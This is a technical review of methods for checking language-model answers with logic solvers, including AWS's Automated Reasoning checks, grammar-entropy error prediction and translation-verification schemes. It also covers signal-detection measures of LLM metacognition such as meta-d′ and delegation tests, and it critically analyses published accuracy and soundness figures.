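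A "valid" verdict applies only to what the variables can express. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might find this valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine, although the output will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated. The service monitors answers but doesn't block them, so the customer's software has to decide whether to show, rewrite or withhold each one.

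### What 99% soundness measures

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing answers or merging contradictory ones. The final set had 563 examples, of which 377 were valid. ARc processed each example three times, giving 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the policy rules beforehand.

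The table compares ARc with some of the alternatives. The language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the single-judge version, reads the document and decides directly. SelfCheckGPT checks whether several sampled responses are consistent, and LINC is an earlier system that translates text into logic.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
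| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

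Soundness here has a special meaning:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals ÷ all decisions = 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689 = 99.4%

Soundness differs from precision, which is the chance that an approved answer is right. About one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong. A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67% on this data, because two-thirds of the examples are valid. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall. They chose soundness because customers who run chatbots want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval.

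ARc failed to confirm 962 of 1,131 valid answers, or 85%. Much of its advantage in soundness comes from approving so little. If the single judge with extended reasoning had randomly discarded approvals until only 10 wrong ones remained, it would have matched ARc's soundness and kept about 127 right ones. ARc approved 169 right ones, which is better, but by much less than a comparison of soundness alone would imply. LINC approved even less, and it failed to produce a usable translation on 696 decisions.

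Ten wrong approvals is also a small sample, and because each example was run three times, they could come from as few as four examples. An and colleagues add that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

AWS is less careful in its advertising. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) makes the claim in its title, and *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the published test, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%. Of these measures, only soundness reached 99%.

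All but one of the researchers who ran the test work at AWS, and their altered version of ConditionalQA is not public. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) repeats the soundness figure from an earlier version of the paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) but does not test the system. No outside group appears to have published an evaluation of the service.

### The price of agreement

Requiring all three translations to agree, instead of using one, reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and right ones from 317 to 169, so it lost about nine right approvals for each wrong one it avoided. Agreement is still some evidence that an approval is right, because discarding approvals at random until 10 wrong ones remained would have kept only about 117 right ones.

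Relaxing the requirement to two out of three recovered very little recall, perhaps because of how the service combines its findings. According to AWS's documentation, any translation below the threshold adds a "translation ambiguous" finding, and the overall result is the worst finding. One differing translation can therefore still prevent approval, even when the other two agree. Producing three translations also takes time, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

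A language model can use ARc's feedback to revise an answer that ARc did not confirm. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that ARc classified as valid from 9% to 46%. The feedback helped most when it identified a missing condition. Within five rounds, 69% of answers with a "satisfiable" finding became valid, compared with 25% of those found ambiguous.

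But ARc judged these revisions, and repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to get through. On ConditionalQA, ARc approved 23.6% of answers after up to ten rounds. An and colleagues measured ARc's soundness on these answers against the three language-model judges and got 89.9%. The judges therefore disputed 10.1% of all the answers, or about 43% of those ARc had approved. The judges may be wrong in many of these cases, since they confirmed only a third of the valid answers in the main test. Human labels for the revised answers would show how often the judges were wrong.

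### When every translator makes the same mistake

Redundant translation relies on models disagreeing when they make mistakes. Suppose each of three models mistranslates 10% of statements, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. Even if three wrong translations always matched, only 0.001 ÷ 0.730, or 0.14%, of the unanimous translations would be wrong.

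Now suppose that 5% of statements contain a phrase that every model misreads in the same way. To keep each model's total error rate at 10%, let each also make independent errors on 5.26% of the other statements. Then:

all wrong = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.050

all right = 0.95 × 0.9474³ ≈ 0.808

The share of unanimous translations that are wrong is now 0.050 ÷ 0.858, or 5.8%, about 40 times as high as before. Adding more models makes it worse:

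| | One model | Three agree | Ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: statements accepted | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| Independent errors: accepted translations that are wrong | 10% | 0.14% | Almost 0% |
| Partly shared errors: statements accepted | 100% | 86% | 60% |
| Partly shared errors: accepted translations that are wrong | 10% | 5.8% | 8.3% |

With ten models, the shared errors all survive, while independent slips cause the system to reject more of the correct translations.

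*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same answer, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same company. That study used general benchmarks. The correlation may be weaker for translation into logic, because there are many more ways to get a formula wrong than a benchmark question, but the recurring patterns in *Know Your Limits* suggest that it does not disappear.

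ARc's results also suggest that different translations tend to share errors. Ten of the 27 wrong approvals remained when all three translations had to agree, many more than expected if translation errors were independent. Some of the ten may come from wrong policy rules or wrong labels in the test set, and the evaluation does not separate these causes.

Acar and Goldweber, who also work at AWS, translated 64 security properties for cloud systems into logic, with up to ten candidate formulas for each. All the candidates agreed on 44 properties. On the other 20, taking the most common formula was unsafe in five cases, because it permitted a configuration that the property forbids. In one case, the property requires every method in a web interface to have logging enabled, but the most common formula accepted an interface with no methods, which AWS treats as a violation. Acar and Goldweber report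 accuracy only for the 20 disputed properties. The error rate for the 44 unanimous translations would be more useful for judging ARc.

Another check translates the formula back into English and then into logic again, and compares the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested it on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A separate language model found signs of changed meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in rules whose two formulas differed as in rules whose formulas matched. Amrollahi and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation, because both formulas can be wrong in the same way. For example, if the first translation changes "after one year" to "within one year", the later translations can preserve the error.

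Acar and Goldweber's own method orders the candidate formulas from strict to permissive and starts with the strict ones. Before moving to a more permissive formula, it uses a language model to check only whether the extra cases that formula allows still satisfy the English sentence. In the logging example, the extra case is an interface with no methods, which the model classified as non-compliant, so the method kept the strict formula. The method was safe on all 20 disputed properties, while using the same model to judge each whole formula was unsafe on five. A larger test with 152 disputed statements found at least three unsafe choices. The same Claude model wrote the candidates, judged the extra cases and flagged suspect results for human review, so a misreading could affect every stage.

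*FOL-Proof* (2026) relies less on a model's judgment. It uses fixed rules to derive the permitted readings of a sentence and certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. This would catch a reversed condition even if every model had made the same mistake, provided the rules can handle the sentence. It cannot determine which reading of an ambiguous sentence the writer intended.

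### Errors in the policy rules

Agreement between translations of a statement does not protect against a wrong policy rule, because the solver applies the same rules to every translation. If 5% of questions depend on a rule that gives the wrong verdict, 5% of verdicts are wrong even when every statement is translated perfectly. Including the 0.14% translation error from the independent case raises the total to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9986, or about 5.1%. More translators can reduce this total by only about 0.1 percentage points.

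Wrong rules also cause repeated errors. A random mistranslation affects one question, but the "within one year" rule would approve leave for every new employee who asked. ARc does not use several independent translations for the policy document. Using them would catch some mistakes, but the models could still share a misreading, as they can with statements.

Some wrong rules can be detected because they contradict other rules. An and colleagues found an example in Ryanair's refund policy, which first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions. The language model turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions. When a test question concerned a passenger the airline had refused to let board, one rule denied the refund and another granted it, so ARc returned "impossible" and identified both rules. The misread leave rule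 might not contradict any other rule, and then only a person or a test with a known answer would expose it.

Reviewing the Ryanair rules took several hours. On 62 test items, the review reduced wrong approvals from two to zero and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. The test had only 18 items that ARc should not have approved, so the result is consistent with an actual false-approval rate of up to about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test items while revising the rules, and only about a third of the items were new.

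The review also found gaps in the policy. The policy offers a possible refund when a flight departs at least five hours late, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. Three models could agree on either reading, and only Ryanair could decide which is right.

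## Predicting when a language model has written the wrong logic

Amazon's service gives a verdict only when separate translations agree in meaning. Variation among many translations by a single model might also reveal translation errors, which lead the solver to reason validly about the wrong claim. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100 programs for the same question and used differences in their structure to predict whether the solver's answer would be wrong.

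### When translating into logic helps

The researchers first tested whether translation improves answers. As a baseline, five models answered questions from four collections in ordinary text. For the same questions, they also wrote programs in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers, and the solver Z3 worked out the answers.

ProofWriter and ProntoQA give every fact and rule in simple sentences. FOLIO has more complex logic problems written by people, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning in text, then with the solver.

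| Model | ProofWriter | ProntoQA (true statements only) | FOLIO | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9 → 94.2 | 100 → 99.8 | 94.5 → 50.0 | 78.3 → 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 80.6 → 58.0 | 100 → 45.0 | 93.3 → 59.6 | 82.9 → 67.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.2 → 49.4 (partial run) | 99.4 → 74.4 | 92.5 → 52.0 | 85.8 → 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0 → 66.6 | 98.2 → 90.0 | 90.1 → 56.3 | 71.9 → 53.6 |
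| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40.6 → 75.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 73.2 | 67.6 → 45.0 |

Ganguly and colleagues summarise these results as ranging from a gain of 34.8 percentage points on logical tasks to a loss of 44.5 on factual ones. Flash-Lite made that gain on ProofWriter, and o3-mini had that loss on FOLIO, which is also a logic dataset, so the contrast between logical and factual tasks is misleading. DeepSeek-v3 lost even more, dropping 55 points on ProntoQA.

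Some of the programs barely used the solver's ability to reason. For the StrategyQA question of whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, the model wrote one program that declared two unknown numbers, required the first to be larger, and checked whether this was possible. In another, it set the numbers to 16 and 1. The solver returns "satisfiable" for both, but only because the model wrote the conclusion into the program. This may explain why Flash-Lite's programs led to "yes" on 269 of the 281 questions whose answer was "no".

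On FOLIO, the programs written by Gemini 2.0 Flash classified all 42 false statements as true. Answering "true" every time would have scored 62.5%, more than the 56.3% Gemini scored with the solver.

### Why token probabilities miss the errors

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads this probability, so a high value indicates uncertainty about the next token. The researchers had access to these probabilities only for DeepSeek-v3. Across the four collections, token entropy predicted this model's errors with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

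Ganguly and colleagues argue that token measures do not separate uncertainty about the translation from uncertainty about the reasoning. A simpler reason to expect these measures to do badly is that token uncertainty may have little to do with whether the logic is correct. The Genghis Khan programs use "GC", "KN" and "people_genghis" for the same quantity, and uncertainty about which name to use raises entropy without affecting the answer. A model can also assign high probability to every token of a rule that reverses "if" and "then".

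### Turning 100 programs into a grammar

A grammar for a programming language describes how to build a program by replacing placeholders until only finished code remains. A probabilistic context-free grammar has five parts:

G = (V, Σ, R, S, p)

V is the set of placeholders, Σ is the set of symbols that can appear in finished code, and S is the placeholder that every program starts from. R is the set of production rules, each of which replaces one placeholder with symbols, placeholders or both. The function p gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each placeholder add up to 1.

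SMT-LIB already has a published grammar, so the researchers only had to estimate the probabilities. They broke each question's 100 programs down into the rules that produce them and calculated:

p(rule) = number of times the rule appears ÷ number of times its placeholder appears

They also added 1 to each rule's count, so that a rule missing from the samples would keep a small probability. The entropy of a placeholder A measures how varied its replacements are:

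H(A) = −Σ p(rule) × log₂ p(rule)

Suppose a placeholder called "claim" has two production rules:

claim → if A, then B

claim → not A, or B

If the programs use the first rule 90 times and the second 10 times, the entropy without the added counts is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If they use each rule 50 times, it rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two rules. If they always use the same rule, it is zero.

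Grammar entropy averages these values over all the placeholders, weighting each by π(A), its share of the replacements:

H(G) = Σ π(A) × H(A)

Suppose "claim" accounts for a fifth of all replacements and uses each of its two rules equally often, while every other symbol always uses the same rule. The grammar entropy is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits.

A model that understands a sentence should formalise it in much the same way each time. But the two rules in this example mean the same thing, so high entropy can come from harmless differences in style. Low entropy can also be misleading, because a model that misreads a sentence the same way 100 times may produce no variation. Some differences in meaning, such as "if A, then B" versus "if B, then A", don't affect the rule counts, because SMT-LIB's grammar uses the same kind of placeholder for both sides of an implication.

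### Which signals predicted errors

Ganguly and colleagues compared 25 signals on 100 questions from each collection. Most describe the grammar, such as its entropy or how deeply its rules can nest. Others measure how often repeated attempts give the same answer, either in text or through the solver. Four combine several signals, and one of these is a logistic regression that learns a weight for each. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the solver's answer was right.

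| Signal | o3-mini, ProofWriter | Flash-Lite, ProofWriter | o3-mini, StrategyQA | DeepSeek-v3, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar entropy | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement among text answers | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Agreement among solver answers | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Learned combination | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The abstract presents the AUROC of 0.93 as evidence that grammar entropy works on logic, but the same signal was almost useless for Flash-Lite on the same collection. The 0.93 is also weak evidence because o3-mini's error rate in this test was 1.06%, which fits one error in 94 questions. With a single error, an AUROC of 0.93 means only that the question o3-mini got wrong was near one end of the ranking by grammar entropy.

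Chance could easily produce such a ranking. None of the 100 AUROC values for this task is below 0.5, although useless signals should fall below it about half the time. The researchers therefore probably chose the direction of each signal, such as whether high or low entropy indicates an error, after seeing the results. With only one error in 94 questions and the direction chosen afterwards, a useless signal would reach an AUROC of 0.93 about one time in seven, and the study tried many signals.

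The results for DeepSeek-v3 on StrategyQA are more convincing because the model made many more errors. They also allow a fairer comparison between grammar entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.71, and token entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.59. The structure of the programs seems to contain some extra information, but not enough to identify errors reliably.

The researchers left FOLIO out of this part of the study because the models could not consistently write robust programs for it. They also avoided pairings of model and dataset where the solver's answers were close to random guessing. The signals are therefore untested in some of the cases where translation failed most often.

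Ganguly and colleagues also predicted whether the solver's answer would match the model's answer in text. For Flash-Lite on StrategyQA, the best single signal was the kurtosis of the rule probabilities, a measure of extreme values. Its AUROC was 0.87, apparently because the model switched between very short and very long programs. But a system can check for a match directly by asking the model for its text answer, which takes far less computation than writing 100 programs.

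### What abstaining achieved

The learned combination can also decide which questions to decline. These are the results at the thresholds the researchers selected:

| Model and collection | Error rate before | Answer rate | Error rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 1.1% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 22.0% | 90% | 15.6% | 29% |
| Flash-Lite, ProofWriter | 18.7% | 95% | 16.0% | 15% |
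| DeepSeek-v3, StrategyQA | 37.0% | 95% | 33.7% | 9% |

The paper's headline range of reductions, 14% to 100%, leaves out the 9% reduction for DeepSeek-v3. The 100% reduction is probably a single avoided error.

On StrategyQA, the system declined very few right answers. The percentages imply that o3-mini would have been wrong on 8 of the 10 questions the system declined for it, and DeepSeek-v3 on all 5. But 32 of DeepSeek-v3's 37 errors remained. Declining more questions can remove more errors. The system can also decide which questions to decline by checking whether the solver's answers agree, which requires no grammar. For Flash-Lite on ProofWriter, this cut the error rate by 44%, to 10.6%, while the system still answered 80% of the questions.

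These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers chose thresholds that worked well on the test questions and don't describe testing the regression on separate questions. A developer can decide whether to use the solver by comparing the filtered system with plain text answers. DeepSeek-v3 got 82.9% of StrategyQA questions right in text, but only 66.3% of its solver answers were right after filtering, so answering in text would be better. For Flash-Lite on ProofWriter, the solver is clearly worth using.

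Writing 100 programs for each question takes a lot of computation, although analysing them takes little. *ATA* (2025), a proposal for trustworthy AI agents, criticises the wider family of such methods for having a language model formalise every new problem at run time. Developers may also need to reset the thresholds when they change the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, because grammar entropy rises with temperature.

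All five models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones probably make fewer translation errors, but the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to predict. Three methods from 2026 use newer models, but they check translations in other ways, so they do not show whether grammar entropy still works. They also use different test data, so their results cannot be used to rank them.

### Comparing meaning instead of structure

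Acar and Goldweber's method chooses among candidate formulas for security properties. To avoid the problem of harmless variety, it first uses a solver to merge formulas that mean the same thing, so "if A, then B" and "not A, or B" count as one candidate. It then arranges the candidates in an entailment graph, where a strict formula *u* points to a more permissive formula *v* if *v* allows everything *u* allows.

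Their main example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", in a setting that requires two independent layers of security. A language model proposes four formulas:

- The request must have a security certificate and a signed token.
- The request must have a certificate and come from an approved internet address.
- The request must have a certificate.
- The request must have some kind of credential.

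The method moves from strict formulas to more permissive ones. At each step from a formula *u* to a more permissive *v*, a language model judges only the cases that *v* accepts and *u* does not (*v* AND NOT *u*). In this search, both two-layer formulas are sufficient but a certificate alone is not, so the method goes no further.

Another search moves the other way to find what the sentence definitely requires. In this example, the language model accepts that the sentence requires a certificate, but not that it requires a token or an approved address in particular. The difference between the two results is a formula for what remains unclear:

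ambiguity = required AND NOT sufficient

Here that means requests that all have certificates, though neither of the proposed second layers covers all of them. The system can then ask whether some other second layer would be acceptable. Grammar entropy is only a number, so a user can't tell from it what to clarify.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formula is safe to enforce if the language model never accepts a step that it should reject. Wrongly rejecting a step only makes the formula stricter than necessary. The safety guarantee holds even if all the candidates are poor, although the search may then find nothing usable.

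The graph method was safe on all 20 disputed cloud properties. Universal Self-Consistency, which asks a language model to pick the candidate most consistent with the others, was unsafe on two of them. Having the model judge whole formulas without the graph was less safe, and it rejected every candidate on six properties. Asking about small differences between formulas therefore seems to help, at least on this small sample.

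However, the software does not fully implement the theorem, because it assumes that the strictest candidates are sufficient instead of checking them. In the larger test of 152 statements, ten had no sufficient candidate. The researchers found these cases by hand and counted them as abstentions, but the software would not have abstained on them by itself.

### Checking each fact against the source

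Comparing candidates cannot expose a mistake they all share. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) instead checks whether the source text supports each fact or rule before the solver can use it.

Their design also limits which facts the model may write. For a question about parental leave, it could write that an employee works full-time and has 18 months of service, but not that she is eligible, because eligibility must be derived from a rule. This restriction would block programs like those about Genghis Khan, which include the answer as a fact for the solver to confirm. The model could still misread a permitted fact, such as the months of service.

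The system translates each question twice and answers only if the two results agree. In the test on ContractNLI, a collection of questions about what contracts imply, a language model then rechecked the facts behind each answer. To isolate the effect of rechecking, Li and colleagues kept the translations fixed and compared agreement alone with agreement plus rechecking.

With a DeepSeek model, 252 wrong answers passed the agreement test. Rechecking withheld 63 of them (25%), along with 51 right answers. Together with the study's other figures, these counts imply that accuracy on answered questions rose from about 86% to 89%, while the answer rate fell from about 85% to 80%. With another model, Seed, rechecking withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 right ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a user considers a wrong answer much worse than a missing one.

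When the system withholds an answer, it can pass the question to the same DeepSeek model for an ordinary, unchecked answer. With this fallback, 83.3% of all ContractNLI answers were right, compared with 79.9% for the model reasoning in text alone.

Most of the improvement on tasks with long chains of reasoning came from the solver rather than the checks. On 240 legal questions that each required two to four steps, a single translation followed by the solver got 98.8% right, compared with 87.9% for the best text baseline. The checked system answered 233 questions (97.1%), all correctly, and declined the other seven. In those runs, the restriction on which facts the model could write appeared only in the prompt and was not enforced. The researchers later tested enforcement by adding forbidden conclusions to recorded outputs.

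The checks still fail when the model repeats a mistake. On the legal questions, the checked system beat the better text baseline for two of the five models tested, matched it for one, and was 7.9 points worse for the other two. Those two models tended to make the same errors in both translations. The model that does the rechecking can also make the same error in interpretation.

### Telling bad translation from bad reasoning

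When the text to translate is itself a piece of reasoning, the solver may reject a step because the step is wrong or because the translation distorted it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes in *SymDiag* by encoding each step twice in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

One encoding translates the step directly. For the other, the model first restates the step more strictly, making hidden assumptions explicit, and then translates the restatement. A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two encodings. Large differences suggest a translation error. The Self-Auditor also makes small changes that fit the original text, such as renaming a variable, and attributes the failure to the translation if the failure disappears.

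If the encodings pass this audit, the solver tests whether the step follows from what came before:

earlier facts AND constraints AND NOT the step's claim

If nothing can satisfy all of these at once, the step is valid. Otherwise, the solver can produce a counterexample. Suppose the reasoning is that all Toyotas are cars, this vehicle is a car, and therefore it is a Toyota. A Ford satisfies both premises but not the conclusion. The system returns the counterexample to the original model, which uses it to revise the step.

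Cui and colleagues tested the method on 240 hand-checked examples of reasoning from mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It distinguished sound from flawed reasoning with an F1 score of 70.7, the highest of the methods compared, which included language-model judges that used the same underlying model. Removing the solver's step-by-step checks reduced the score most, though removing the Self-Auditor also reduced it substantially.

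This is only indirect evidence that the system can separate the two causes. The human labels record whether the reasoning was sound, not whether a translation error caused a failed check. The study also reports that translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero after three rounds of feedback, but this figure counts only syntax failures in the Prolog code, which a solver would reject anyway. The same model writes both encodings, so both may contain the same mistranslation in code that runs. Inserting known mistranslations into the encodings of sound reasoning would show how many the Self-Auditor can find.

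## Tests that separate self-knowledge from task skill

Researchers have judged most of the monitors described so far by how well they predict errors, but their scores depend partly on how good the system is at its main task. A driving system that recognises pedestrians correctly in 98 of 100 images can look self-aware by reporting 98% confidence every time, but this doesn't help find its two errors. Psychologists face the same problem when they test people who are good at a task. One solution is signal detection theory, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart.

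### Evidence, d′ and meta-d′

The theory separates a first-order task, such as deciding whether an image shows a pedestrian, from the second-order task of judging whether that decision was right.

It assumes that each image produces some amount of internal evidence for a pedestrian. The amounts follow one bell curve for images with a pedestrian and another for images without one. The system answers "pedestrian" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. First-order skill, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

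d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of images with a pedestrian that get the answer "pedestrian", and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without one that get that answer. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A system with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

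The same evidence can also support a confidence rating, because answers are more often right when the evidence is far from the criterion. First-order skill therefore limits second-order skill. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the extreme case of someone who answers at random and is right only by luck, so nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that a system would need to produce its actual confidence ratings if it used its evidence perfectly. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a ratio of 0 means the ratings are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

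### Equal accuracy, different self-knowledge

Suppose two systems each classify 1,000 images, half of which show a pedestrian, and report high or low confidence. Both have a d′ of 2.

| | Right answers | Of these, high confidence | Wrong answers | Of these, high confidence | Meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 841 | 500 (59%) | 159 | 23 (14%) | 2 | 1 |
| System B | 841 | 500 (59%) | 159 | 57 (36%) | 1 | 0.5 |

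The calculation uses formulas from Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*. If a system makes both kinds of error equally often and uses its evidence perfectly, they simplify to:

high confidence when right = Φ(d′/2 − t) ÷ Φ(d′/2)

high confidence when wrong = Φ(−d′/2 − t) ÷ Φ(−d′/2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z, and t is how far the evidence must be from the criterion for the system to report high confidence. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that, with a suitable t, reproduces both observed shares. For system A, a d′ of 2 and a t of 1 give 59% and 14%. System B's meta-d′ is 1, with a t of 0.725, although the d′ calculated from its answers is 2. As a result, about 10% of system B's high-confidence answers are wrong, compared with 4% of system A's.

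AUROC, the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would capture only part of this difference. System B has an AUROC of 0.62. A weaker system, with a d′ of 1 and 69% of images right, could have the same AUROC even though it uses its evidence perfectly.

Barrett and colleagues found that meta-d′ stays stable when the criterion moves but can become unstable in extreme cases. Very accurate systems are also hard to measure. If a system misses two of 100 pedestrians instead of one, z(hit rate) falls from 2.33 to 2.05, so a single miss has a large effect on d′.

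### Three language models

*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied these measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 10,000 sentences, or 20,000 for the first task, where d′ was above 3. The table shows the ratio, with AUROC in brackets.

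| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

The ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 across the three models and from 0.83 to 0.87 for GPT-5. All were clearly below 1, so every model's confidence reflected only part of the information behind its answers.

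The two measures sometimes rank results differently. DeepSeek's AUROC on the first task was higher than Mistral's on the second, but its ratio was lower. DeepSeek was much better at its task (d′ of 3.2, against 2.3), which raised its AUROC. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) also found that efficiency varied substantially between four smaller models, using 224,000 trials.

The ratio has its own weaknesses. It assumes normally distributed evidence and suits tasks with two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean also cite findings that it is not fully independent of task skill and changes with the design of the confidence scale.

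### Caution when errors cost more

In another experiment, Servajean and Servajean warned the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. They did not ask for confidence. Instead, they measured how far the criterion moved:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 means no leaning towards either answer. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's criterion was −0.13 with no warning, −1.21 when one answer was risky and 1.00 when the other was. At its usual d′, the shift to −1.21 means GPT-5 avoided the risky answer on about half of the sentences where that answer was correct, compared with about 15% without a warning. Only GPT-5's criterion shifted significantly in every comparison. DeepSeek's criterion on the first task stayed between 0.14 and 0.31.

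A model with no self-knowledge could become more cautious by switching to the safe answer at random, but this would also make it worse at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. In the GPT-5 example, d′ would fall from 2.3 to about 1.5. Only four of the study's 27 comparisons of d′ between risk settings showed a clear change, so the models seem to have switched mostly where their evidence was weak. This is less clear for GPT-5 on the missing "the", where d′ differed by about 40% between settings.

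### Declining and delegating

A language model's stated confidence may only imitate how people write about confidence. Opt-out tests, which psychologists developed for animals, look at behaviour instead. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces one such test, the Delegate Game. A model sees how well a teammate answered earlier questions, then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, to get the team as many right answers as possible. Ackerman first asked the model the same questions without the option to delegate, to check whether it later delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

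A model could do well here by detecting that a question looks hard, which requires no information about itself. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what other variables explain. He controlled for topic, question length, the share of non-alphabetic characters and, in one set, human difficulty ratings. Where possible, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

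Many of the 17 models still delegated a larger share of the questions they had got wrong than of those they had got right. The partial correlation between delegation and correctness never exceeded 0.3, but the one between delegation and the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5. Cues in the questions often predicted delegation at least as well, and some cues were misleading. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the team's better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

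In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence causes models to abstain. They measured four models' confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. Confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of declining as the alternative predictors, which included the question's meaning and how easily a search could find relevant information.

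They then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Shifting the activity towards the pattern typical of high confidence made the model decline less often, and shifting it the other way made the model decline more often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but they had chosen the "high confidence" examples partly by how little probability the model assigned to declining. The change may therefore have affected the tendency to decline as well as confidence.

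### Does accuracy predict self-knowledge?

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions. On most of them, a model could keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is how much more often it withdrew wrong answers than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, 39 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall task score but kept nearly all its answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all were right.

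The rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring are better described as unrelated than as largely inverted, which is Cacioli's description. The published ranks of the 19 models imply a correlation between about 0 and −0.3. The self-monitoring measure is also unreliable for the most accurate models. Gemini 3 Flash made only one error on one set of 88 questions, which gives almost no evidence of how it treats its errors.

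Petrova, Burden and Wynne reached a similar conclusion in *MetaLoop*, using seven tasks, 12 models and 460 people. Accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability, and very accurate models routinely approved their own errors. Most models gave usable confidence signals but did not act on them well, and only one combined good calibration with sensible bets. People also failed to act on what they knew, but because they were too afraid of losses rather than overconfident like the models. The published summary gives no figures for these effects, so their size is hard to judge.

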